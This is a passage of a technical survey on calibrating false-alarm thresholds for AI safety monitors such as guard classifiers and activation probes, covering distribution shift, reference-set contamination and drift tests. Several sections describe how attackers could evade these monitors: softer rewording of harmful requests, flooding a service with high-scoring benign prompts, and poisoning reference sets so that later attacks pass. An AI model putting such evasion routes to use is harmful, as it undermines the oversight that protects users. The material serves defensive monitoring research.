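Averages over families also hide how sharply detection can change near the threshold. SAA is a family of jailbreaks that attach an optimised string of text to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK with the ToxicChat threshold flagged 5.4% of 500 benign prompts and detected 11.4% of SAA prompts. At a slightly lower threshold, it flagged 7.6% of the benign prompts, which is eleven more false alarms, and detected every SAA prompt.

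The original SAA prompts all make the same underlying request, which could explain why their scores are so close together. But when Tehabsim and colleagues attached SAA strings to 850 different requests, MTK still detected only 11.2% of them at the stricter threshold, compared with 93.5% without the strings.

With a few dozen references, which side of this jump the operator's threshold falls on would depend largely on luck. For example, an operator might set the threshold at the second-highest score from forty independent, well-matched references. If the two measured false-alarm rates are exact, then by the beta law, 64% of such reference sets would give a threshold at least as high as the one that misses nearly all SAA prompts, and 18% would give one low enough to catch them all. The operator can't tell from benign scores which kind of threshold they have, because both look reasonable for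 a 5% false-alarm budget.

### Ten thousand references from another service

Karne's experiments show the same problem with a much larger reference set. Karne took 10,000 opening prompts from WildChat, removed those marked as toxic, and set a threshold for each of seven monitors so that it flagged 1% of the remaining prompts. Four of the monitors were text classifiers, and three read the internal activations of Gemma-4-31B, the model they protected.

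With that many independent references, random error in the threshold is small. For nine reference sets in ten, the false-alarm rate on further WildChat prompts should fall between about 0.8% and 1.2%. But when Karne applied the thresholds to similarly filtered prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, they flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. When the thresholds were high enough to flag only 1% of the LMSYS prompts, they flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

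Both collections contain real users' prompts, so replacing curated data with user data is not enough by itself to prevent a mismatch. One visible difference is language, with English making up 46% of the WildChat prompts and 79% of the LMSYS prompts. In 28% of the LMSYS prompts, markers had replaced personal details, which a monitor might score as unusual. Some of the additional flags could also be correct if the filters missed harmful prompts.

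If the scores were normally distributed, these results would correspond to a shift of 0.27 to 0.53 standard deviations, and the MTK results on ToxicChat would correspond to a shift of 0.45 to 1.04. The half-standard-deviation example is therefore moderate compared with published tests.

As with Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors, correcting the threshold reduced detection. Karne identified 344 harmful requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly, and counted how many of the answered versions each monitor missed:

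| Monitor | Missed, WildChat threshold | Missed, LMSYS threshold |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 270 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
| Attention probe | 259 | 328 |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 283 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 326 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |

The ranking of the monitors also changes with the dataset used to set the threshold. With the WildChat threshold, Qwen3Guard missed fewer requests than Latent Guard, but with the LMSYS threshold it missed 47 more. An operator who picks a monitor based on published results from someone else's traffic may therefore pick the one that misses more requests on their own.

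### Attacks that look ordinary

The false-alarm guarantee covers only benign items. If an attacker finds a way to make harmful prompts score lower, the detection rate falls, perhaps to zero. The reference scores, the threshold and the benign live scores all stay the same, so the false-alarm rate remains within its budget.

Rewording a harmful request can be enough to evade a monitor. Karne had each of 647 harmful requests worded in three ways, from indirect to blunt, with the same intent. With thresholds set to flag 1% of WildChat prompts, Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% and 15%. Nobody optimised these requests against the monitors, and Tehabsim and colleagues tested published jailbreaks whose writers had no access to the detectors. A determined attacker could therefore probably do better against both sets of monitors.

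An attacker can still disrupt the false-alarm rate by flooding the service with harmless prompts written to score high, leaving reviewers no time for other flagged prompts. If the operator counts the flood as benign, the attacker has deliberately shifted the live benign data away from the reference set. An attacker can also disrupt the rate by getting harmful examples into the reference set.

### Anomalies in the reference set

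Contamination usually has the opposite effect from the shifts measured above. A harmful example that scores high pushes the threshold up, which lowers the false-alarm rate and lets more harmful items through. The operator is unlikely to notice, because a low false-alarm rate looks like good performance.

If 1% of the examples in a source are attacks, a random sample of 59 has a 45% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁹) of containing at least one. The 59-example rule uses the highest score as the threshold, so if a single attack outscores every benign reference, the monitor flags only items more unusual than that attack. The ordinary rank rule is less vulnerable when it sets the threshold at a lower-ranked score. With forty references and a 5% budget, the threshold is the second-highest score. If one attack has the highest score, the threshold is the highest of the 39 benign scores, and the expected false-alarm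 rate falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. If two attacks outscore every benign reference, the threshold is an attack's score. At 1% contamination, a sample of forty has a 6% chance of containing at least two attacks.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a general formula. Suppose the reference set holds n₀ benign examples and n₁ anomalies, all independent, and let L be the expected share of those anomalies that score at or below the threshold. Then

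expected false-alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − L).

The expression in the second pair of brackets is positive if L is less than 1 − α. Contamination therefore makes the threshold cautious as long as the anomalies in the reference set exceed it more often than the budget allows for benign items. Any detector that does better than chance on those anomalies meets this condition. With 97 benign examples, three anomalies that all score above the threshold, and a 5% budget, the bound is 2.1%.

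The condition fails if the anomalies score low, as they might if an attacker designed them to look ordinary, but the false-alarm rate can then rise only slightly. If all three anomalies fall below the threshold, L is 1 and the bound is 5.2%. Even with ten anomalies among 100 references, the bound is 5.5%. A modest amount of contamination therefore can't cause an overshoot like those on ToxicChat.

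Anomalies in the reference set can greatly reduce detection, especially when their share exceeds the false-positive budget. Suppose 5% of a large reference set is anomalous, the budget is 1%, and the detector ranks every anomaly above every benign item. A threshold that flags the top 1% of the reference set then flags only about a fifth of its anomalies. If live anomalies have the same score distribution, the monitor catches only about a fifth of them too, even though the detector's AUROC is 1.

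### Removing anomalies without creating a shift

Bashari and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning a reference set. Naive-Trim deletes the highest scores, up to the estimated number of anomalies. This also deletes benign examples that score high, which produces the selection error described above. Label-Trim sends the m highest-scoring references to a human reviewer and deletes only those the reviewer finds to be anomalous.

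Label-Trim provably keeps the expected false-alarm rate to at most α + 1/(n₀ + 1), and lower still if high-scoring anomalies remain. The proof requires m to be at most α(n + 1), so the reviewer looks only at references at or above the original threshold.

In the main comparison, the benign examples were photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and the anomalies came from six other collections. The reviewer could label 50 examples. The table shows averages over the six collections for a 1% budget, with detection relative to the uncleaned reference set:

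| Share of anomalies | False alarms, uncleaned | False alarms, Naive-Trim | False alarms, Label-Trim | Detection, Label-Trim | Detection, all anomalies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17 times | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.52 times | 1.55 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.79 times | 1.96 times |

With 5% contamination, the monitor made about half as many detections using the uncleaned set as it would have with a clean one. Label-Trim recovered most of the lost detections, while Naive-Trim exceeded the false-alarm budget at every level of contamination. Label-Trim did worse as contamination increased, partly because the detector's training data was contaminated at the same rate and the detector became worse at picking out anomalies for review.

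Bashari and colleagues also used the 50 labels on a random sample and kept only the benign examples as references. At a 1% budget, this detected nothing because the resolution floor requires at least 99 references. At a 3% budget, it detected fewer anomalies than the uncleaned set with 1% or 3% contamination, and about as many as the uncleaned set with 5%. A large reference set with a few anomalies can therefore be more useful than a small clean one when the budget is low.

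Label-Trim is designed for large reference sets. With 59 references and a 5% budget, its condition allows the reviewer to check only three examples, and the extra 1/(n₀ + 1) in the guarantee is about 1.7 percentage points. An operator with so few examples would do better to have all of them reviewed, which restores the ordinary guarantee if the reviewer finds every anomaly. The reviewer should not see the scores, because a high score alone may make a benign example look suspicious.

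### Contaminated scoring examples

Anomalies among the scoring examples affect how items are ranked rather than the threshold. Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to a model's parameters and record how the model's loss (its error on a given output) varies for a new item and for each trusted example. If the item uses the same internal processes as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. The detector averages the correlations between the item's loss and each trusted example's loss, and treats a low average as a sign of an anomaly.

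The paper tests the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It reports that detection "degrades gracefully" when up to 5% of the trusted set contains the same trigger as the attack. Averaging correlations across the trusted set helps explain this. Suppose a triggered input has a correlation of 0.9 with other triggered inputs and 0.1 with clean ones. With 5% contamination, its average rises only from 0.10 to 0.14, which would still be well below the average for clean inputs if that were 0.6.

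This tolerance does not extend to a threshold. If 59 references contain 5% anomalies, about three are anomalous, and one high-scoring anomaly is enough to spoil a threshold set at the highest score. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold for a desired false-alarm rate on the trusted set. That would expose the threshold to contamination and use the same examples for both scoring and setting the threshold.

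Other scores are more sensitive to a few odd examples. Tehabsim and colleagues found three formatting errors among the 1,600 prompts in MTK's bank for Llama-2, all in the malicious half. These prompts happened to lie close to SAA prompts, and replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts made MTK worse at ranking SAA prompts. The errors affected ranking more than detection at the 5% threshold.

### Curated examples or live logs

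An operator often has to choose between curated examples, which are clean but may not resemble live traffic, and logs, which resemble it but may contain attacks. If ten in a million items are harmful, a random sample of 59 log entries has only a 0.06% chance of including one, while the curated prompts in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests often at least doubled the false-alarm rate. Logs are riskier when attacks are common, or when an attacker knows that the operator takes reference examples from them. On a service that receives a million items a day, that attacker would need to supply about 10,000 of them, or 1% of the traffic, to have a 45% chance of placing at least one in a random sample of 59.

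## Checking and correcting the threshold after deployment

After deployment, an operator can use live traffic to check whether the threshold still fits. Most of the evidence is easy to collect. For example, the operator can count flags without reading any of them. By reviewing a few items, the operator can also tell a bad threshold from an attack and set a new threshold.

### Counting flags

If π is the share of harmful items in live traffic, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of all live items that the monitor flags is

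flag rate = (1 − π)F + πD.

If ten in a million items are harmful and the monitor detects 80% of them, these detections add only 0.0008 percentage points to the flag rate. The flag rate is then almost exactly the false-alarm rate, so the operator can estimate the false-alarm rate without any labels.

With a 1% budget, 2,000 live items should produce about 20 flags. If items are independent, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 4.4. A count of 60 is nine standard deviations above the expected 20, so the threshold almost certainly does not give a 1% flag rate on this traffic. Correlation between items weakens this evidence, but if the items come from sessions of ten and flags within a session have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation rises to 8.6 and 60 is still far outside the normal range. A count of five would also be a warning, since it suggests the threshold is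 too high, perhaps because an attack got into the reference set.

Three things could explain 60 flags in 2,000 items when about 20 were expected. Benign scores may have risen by about 0.45 standard deviations, which would triple a 1% flag rate if the scores are normally distributed. The reference scores may have been low by chance, making the threshold too low. When the threshold is the highest of 99 reference scores, about 5% of operators would see 60 or more flags in 2,000 items without any shift. There may also have been an attack. If it included 50 harmful items and the monitor caught 40, those and the 20 expected false alarms would bring the total to about 60. Reading the flagged items would distinguish such an attack from the other two explanations, because about 40 of the 60 would be harmful.

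A normal flag rate is not evidence that the monitor detects harmful items, because two problems can leave the rate unchanged. If attackers learn to write prompts that score low, the monitor misses them and the count stays at 20. A drop in benign flags can also offset a rise in harmful ones. If benign scores fall until only four benign items are flagged, and the monitor catches 16 harmful ones, the total is again 20.

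### Betting against the p-values

If an operator checks the count once a day, with a 5% chance of a false warning each time, the chance of at least one false warning in 100 independent days is 99.4%. A conformal test martingale avoids this problem by accumulating evidence in a form the operator can check at any time.

The operator computes the randomised p-value described earlier by ranking each new score among all previous ones, then adds the score to the list. If the scores are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that small p-values will be more common than an even spread would produce. One possible bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1/(2√p) after each item. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. For evenly spread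 p-values the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the expected wealth stays at one unit. A process with this property is called a martingale.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Suppose it reached 20 with a probability above 5%. A gambler who stopped playing at 20 would then have an average final wealth above 20 × 0.05 = 1, the starting wealth, which is impossible in a fair game. An operator can therefore check the wealth after every item and issue a warning when it reaches 20. If the scores remain exchangeable, the chance of ever issuing a warning is at most 5%.

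The argument depends on p-values that do not share the same sampling error, but p-values computed from one fixed reference set do, as Hennhöfer and colleagues point out. In one of every twenty sets of 20 references, at least 13.9% of benign items score above the highest reference. Randomised p-values below 1/21 then occur almost three times as often as they should, for as long as the monitor runs. Betting on small p-values can therefore build up strong evidence of a shift when there is none. Adding each new score to the reference set solves this problem, but after a real shift the set gradually fills with shifted scores and the evidence weakens.

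Long quiet periods also delay detection. While nothing changes, the bet above typically loses about 18% of the wealth per item, because many small losses offset rare large wins. After 100 items, the wealth is around four billionths of a unit. If normally distributed scores then rise by half a standard deviation, the wealth typically grows by 7% per item, so it needs about 310 items to reach 20, compared with about 40 from a fresh start. That calculation assumes a list so long that the new scores barely change it. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard remedy of dividing the starting wealth among several bets, in this case 19. The most cautious bet typically loses only 0.13% per item.

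### Betting on confirmed errors

A test of exchangeability reacts to any change in the scores, including changes that leave the false-alarm rate alone. An operator with some labels can test the error rate directly. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, assume that the correct answer arrives after each decision. They multiply the wealth by

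1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is the loss on that item (1 for an error and 0 otherwise), ε is the error rate the operator will accept, and λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the item arrives. If the expected loss never exceeds ε, the game is fair or unfavourable to the gambler, and Ville's inequality again limits mistaken warnings. The scores do not have to be exchangeable or independent.

In their main test, Timans and colleagues used photographs from CIFAR-10 as the ordinary items and pictures of house numbers as the outliers. They ran the test 50 times for 1,500 steps each, raising the share of outliers by five percentage points every 200 steps. The monitored error rate counted both wrongly flagged photographs and missed outliers. Its limit was 10%, and the allowance for mistaken warnings was also 10%. The obvious alternative, a warning whenever the average error so far exceeds 10%, reacted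 quickly but gave too many mistaken warnings. The betting methods all stayed within the allowance but reacted more slowly, and the multiplying rule above was the fastest of them. They found the same pattern in satellite images taken over several years and in data from a ship's deteriorating turbine. The theoretical delay before a warning is shorter for larger violations and longer when the change comes late, for the reason given above.

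Counting only false alarms greatly reduces the review work for an AI monitor. Let z be 1 if an item is flagged and a reviewer finds it benign, and 0 otherwise. Reviewers then need to read only the flagged items. With a 1% budget, a suitable bet triples the wealth at each confirmed false alarm and multiplies it by 0.98 at every other item. If the true rate is 3%, the wealth takes about 230 items on average to grow from 1 to 20, with about seven false alarms among them. If the true rate is 2%, it takes about 1,500. Such a warning may also mean that the original reference set was unrepresentative by chance, but the threshold needs correcting in that case too.

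Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, compared the two kinds of test on simulated data. They studied a service that answers each question with a set of candidate answers. An error is a set that leaves out the correct one, which corresponds to a false alarm, as in Zwart's work. The error rate was 10% for the first 2,000 questions and then rose:

| Error rate after the change | Detected by question 5,000, betting on errors | Detected by question 5,000, exchangeability test |
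|---|---|---|
| 12.3% | 60.3% | 34.3% |
| 14.6% | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| 41.0% | 98.8% | 97.5% |

For increases to 14.6% or more, the median delay when betting on errors ranged from 139 to 1,101 questions, depending on the size of the change. With no change, the two tests gave warnings in 1.8% and 2.7% of runs, below the 5% allowed. The tests differed more when Dubey and Huo altered the scores without changing any errors. The error test then gave warnings in 0.3% of runs, while the exchangeability test gave them in 14% to 97%, depending on the alteration. The exchangeability test was working correctly, but many of its warnings would be irrelevant to an operator who only wants to know whether reviewers will be overloaded.

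### When the score keeps learning

Ville's inequality does not guarantee a limit on the probability of a false alarm if the monitor's design violates the inequality's assumptions. Han and colleagues studied forecasting models that keep updating after deployment, using a test martingale computed from the same forecast errors the models learn from. They ran the martingale on five public data streams with no injected faults, at a nominal 5% limit. All 135 runs gave at least one warning.

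Part of the problem came from overlapping data. Each forecast covers 96 time steps, so the outcomes used to score two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values. In a simulation where nothing changed and the scoring was perfect, false warnings occurred in 2 or 3 of 60 runs with independent outcomes and in 58 or 59 with overlapping outcomes. Using only one forecast in 96 restored the guarantee. A monitor that scores an agent's last ten actions after every action has the same weakness, since consecutive scores share nine actions.

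In another simulation, the model's own learning caused warnings even though the data did not drift. The model gradually corrected its estimate of the noise in the data, and its scores rose as the estimate improved, so each new score looked unusual compared with earlier ones. Every version that learned the noise level this way, with the standard warm-up and starting values, gave warnings in all 60 runs, while versions that held it fixed gave warnings in one to three. On the real data, fixing the noise level did not stop the warnings, and even the errors of models that never updated triggered the test, so learning was not the only cause.

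A model that keeps learning after deployment can also hide a real change. Han and colleagues' adaptive model adjusted to a sustained change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal, while the frozen model's errors stayed high. An operator who retrains a monitor on live traffic could therefore keep a frozen copy scoring the same items and run the test on that copy's scores.

### Reweighting the references

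If a test finds a shift, the operator may be able to correct the threshold with the old references. Tibshirani and colleagues showed how in 2019, in work that Hennhöfer and Preisach build on. Each reference gets a weight w equal to the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that kind of item is in live benign data than in the reference data. For a new item with score s and weight w₀, the weighted p-value is

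p = (w₀ + total weight of references scoring at least s) / (w₀ + total weight of all references).

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rank p-value. If the weights are correct, flagging items with p ≤ α keeps the expected false-alarm rate within the budget.

The method corrects for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of scores for each kind of input stays the same. It can't correct for a model update that changes the scores of the same prompts. The reference data must also include every kind of benign item that occurs in deployment. If it contains only easy tasks, no weighting can account for the scores of hard ones.

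Suppose 36 of forty references come from chat users and four from programmers, but live traffic is half and half. Each chat reference gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each programming reference gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Kish's effective sample size measures how much information uneven weights leave:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 40²/111, or about 14. The resolution floor, which is the smallest p-value an item can get, also rises for the items that most need the correction. A programmer's item that outscores every reference has a p-value of 5/(5 + 40), or 11%, the same as with eight unweighted references. With a 5% budget, the monitor can't flag anything from programmers, who make up half of its traffic. For chat users the floor is 1.4%.

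Randomising the p-value removes its floor but adds noise in proportion to that floor. The programmer's item gets a random p-value between 0 and 11%, so the monitor flags it 45% of the time, however extreme its score. In general, if no scores tie, the p-value is uniformly distributed over an interval of width w₀/(w₀ + total weight), so its variance is that width squared divided by 12.

In practice the operator has to estimate the weights. Hennhöfer and Preisach train a classifier to tell live items from references and convert its predicted odds into weights. They average many such classifiers and cap the most extreme weights. Forty references are few for this task. Attacks in the live data are also a problem, because an attack unlike any reference is easy to recognise as live and so gets a large weight, which raises its own p-value. If its weight is 20 and the references' weights total 40,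 the lowest p-value it can get is 20/(40 + 20), or 33%.

### What the weighted kernel method gained and gave up

Hennhöfer and Preisach's alternative is a weighted version of the kernel p-value described earlier. Each reference's bell curve counts in proportion to its weight:

p(s) = 1 − Σ (wᵢ/W) Φ((s − sᵢ)/h), summed over the references,

where W is the total weight of the references. The new item's own weight does not appear, so a large one no longer creates a floor. They tested the method in the same experiment as the unweighted kernel:

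| Dataset | Reference scores | Detected, weighted rank | Detected, weighted randomised | Detected, weighted kernel | False discovery rate, weighted kernel | Detected, unweighted kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 106 | 0% | 10% | 42% | 7.8% | 50% |
| Ionosphere | 112 | 0% | 8% | 14% | 4.7% | 30% |
| WDBC | 178 | 0% | 9% | 35% | 9.5% | 39% |
| Breast | 222 | 0% | 4% | 27% | 2.7% | 35% |
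| Vowels | 703 | 0% | 1% | 12% | 3.5% | 12% |
| Cardio | 827 | 2% | 3% | 9% | 3.5% | 9% |
| Satellite | 2,199 | 25% | 26% | 28% | 11.2% | 29% |
| Mammography | 5,461 | 4% | 4% | 8% | 3.7% | 8% |

On the ninth dataset, Musk, every method in the table detected every anomaly. Weighting reduced detection most clearly on WDBC, where the ordinary rank p-value detected 28% of anomalies and the weighted one detected none. The weighted kernel recovered most of the detections lost to weighting. As before, results varied widely between splits, and the 42% on WBC has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

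Like the unweighted kernel, the method gives up any guarantee for a finite reference set. Its large-sample guarantee also requires the estimated weights to approach the true ones. Because the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure may fail with weighted p-values, each batch was screened with a procedure designed for them, but that procedure's guarantee does not cover kernel p-values either.

The experiment also gives no evidence that weighting helps. Hennhöfer and Preisach split each dataset at random, so the benign references and benign test items had the same distribution, with no shift to correct. The unweighted kernel did at least as well as the weighted one on every dataset. The results show that the kernel reduces the performance lost to weighting, but testing whether weighting helps would require benign data that had shifted.

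### Weighting by age

For gradual drift, the operator can favour recent references without estimating a likelihood ratio. The bound of Barber and colleagues, described earlier, also covers weights between 0 and 1. The monitor ranks the new score with these weights and gives the new item a weight of 1, so the expected false-alarm rate is at most

α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how far swapping reference i with the live item changes the distribution. In the earlier example, 39 daily references and a slow rise in scores gave a bound of 16% for a 5% budget. Giving each reference 97% of the weight of the one after it lowers the bound to 14%. Using only the newest 19 lowers it to 10%, and dropping any more would leave no usable threshold.

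In *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) instead learn the weights of past scores. They adjust the weights until recent p-values are spread as evenly as possible between 0 and 1, while keeping the total weight large enough for the smallest budget the operator needs. For a 1% budget, the total must exceed 99. This lets the method find recurring patterns, such as a daily cycle, that weighting by age would miss. But the method treats live scores as mostly benign, so it can adapt to a sustained attack as if it were a benign change.

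### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Another approach ignores the cause of the shift and moves the threshold after each error. Gibbs and Candès proposed the best-known version in 2021. It changes the budget used in the rank rule, lowering it after a false alarm and raising it slightly after each benign item that passes. With forty references, a working budget below 2.4% leaves the monitor with no threshold until the budget recovers. A later extension, which Timans and colleagues describe, moves a decision parameter directly. Applied to a monitor's threshold τ, the rule after each benign item is

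new τ = τ + γ(A − α),

where A is 1 if the monitor flagged the item and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. With a 5% budget and a step of 0.01, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0095, and each benign item that passes lowers it by 0.0005. The two movements balance when one benign item in twenty is flagged.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T benign items, the total change in τ equals γ times the sum of all the differences A − α. The average false-alarm rate therefore differs from α by the total change divided by γT. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the total change can't exceed 1 + γ in either direction, because the threshold stops rising once no score exceeds it and stops falling once every score does. After 10,000 benign items with a step of 0.01, the average must be between about 4% and 6%. The guarantee holds for any sequence of scores, even one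 an attacker chose. But it covers only the average over time, so the monitor could flag nothing for half the period and 10% of benign items for the other half.

The rule depends on identifying which items were benign. When attacks are rare, an operator can treat every unflagged item as benign with little error, but a reviewer must still check the flagged ones. If nobody does, and the rule counts every flag as a false alarm, it holds the total flag rate at 5%. Suppose attacks then make up 10% of traffic and all score higher than every benign item. The threshold rises until the monitor flags only 5% of all items, so it misses half of the attacks while the flag rate looks normal.

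Reviewing the flags does not make every harmful change visible. Dubey and Huo ran an adaptive threshold and a fixed one on the same scores from the language model Qwen2.5, which answered multiple-choice questions with ten options. The target error rate was 10%, and the questions switched to a single subject partway through:

| Questions after the switch | Errors, adaptive | Options kept, adaptive | Errors, fixed | Options kept, fixed |
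|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.1% | 8.8 | 12.6% | 8.6 |
| Computer science | 10.2% | 8.5 | 23.6% | 7.7 |
| Philosophy | 10.7% | 8.9 | 48.6% | 5.7 |

The philosophy questions almost quadrupled the fixed threshold's error rate but barely changed the adaptive threshold's. Dubey and Huo point out that the adaptive method is working as intended, but an operator who watches only its error rate would see little sign of the shift. Their separate betting test, which uses the fixed threshold's errors, gave warnings for both subjects.

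An adaptive threshold could cause an AI monitor to miss attacks without the operator noticing. If benign scores rise, the threshold rises with them, so the false-alarm rate stays within budget while harmful items that used to be flagged now pass. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset thresholds to suit real users' prompts, detection often fell sharply, and an adaptive threshold would make the same kind of change without anyone deciding on it. The operator can detect this by plotting the threshold over time and running the old threshold alongside it, and can limit it by requiring a person to approve any increase above a set ceiling.

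### Recalibrating on reviewed items

The most direct way to correct the threshold is to build a new reference set from live traffic. The operator draws items at random from the whole log, including flagged items, and removes any that reviewers find harmful. The minimum sizes given earlier still apply.

Not all of these items need review, because the threshold depends only on the highest benign scores. With 299 sampled items, the minimum for 95% confidence in a 1% false-positive budget, the threshold is the highest benign score. A reviewer can start at the top of the list and stop at the first benign item. If attacks are rare, the first item reviewed is often benign. Some harmful items may remain lower down, which slightly reduces the number of benign references. If six of the 299 items are harmful, the confidence falls from 95% to 94.7%. To control the false-positive rate on average with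 999 items, the reviewer continues until the tenth benign item. This extends Bashari and colleagues' approach of reviewing only the highest scores, and it depends heavily on those few judgements. Mixing in some lower-scoring items helps to hide the scores from reviewers.

Repeated recalibration needs more data, because each new threshold is another chance to exceed the false-positive budget. Dubey and Huo's protocol divides one allowed failure probability among all attempts, including those the operator discards. To have 95% confidence that ten successive thresholds all meet a 5% budget, each needs 99.5% confidence, which takes 104 benign examples instead of the 59 needed for a single threshold at 95%. If the number of updates has no limit, the operator can give the rth update a share of the failure probability proportional to 1/r². The first update then needs 69 examples and the tenth needs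 158. These guarantees cover the traffic each sample came from, so a further shift still requires one of the tests above.

The protocol also requires the operator to choose the new monitor before drawing fresh examples for it. In one experiment with a target error rate of 10%, Dubey and Huo replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. A threshold set on the new model's scores gave an error rate of 8.9%, but one set on the old model's scores gave 15.4%.

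Automatic updates without review tend to lower the threshold with each refresh if they use only items that passed, as described earlier, and can let attacks contaminate the reference set if they use the whole log. Martinez Gil and colleagues allow for contamination up to a known limit, but this makes the p-values less exact. If up to 2% of past items may be anomalous, a reported p-value of 3% could correspond to a true value as low as 1%.

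Favouring recent items makes this kind of attack easier. Suppose the operator keeps resetting a 1% threshold to the highest score among the latest 99 items, without reviewing them. A single attack that outscores the benign items then sets the threshold for the next 99 items, and later attacks can pass as long as they score no higher. Flagging the first attack does not prevent this if the flagged item still enters the reference set.
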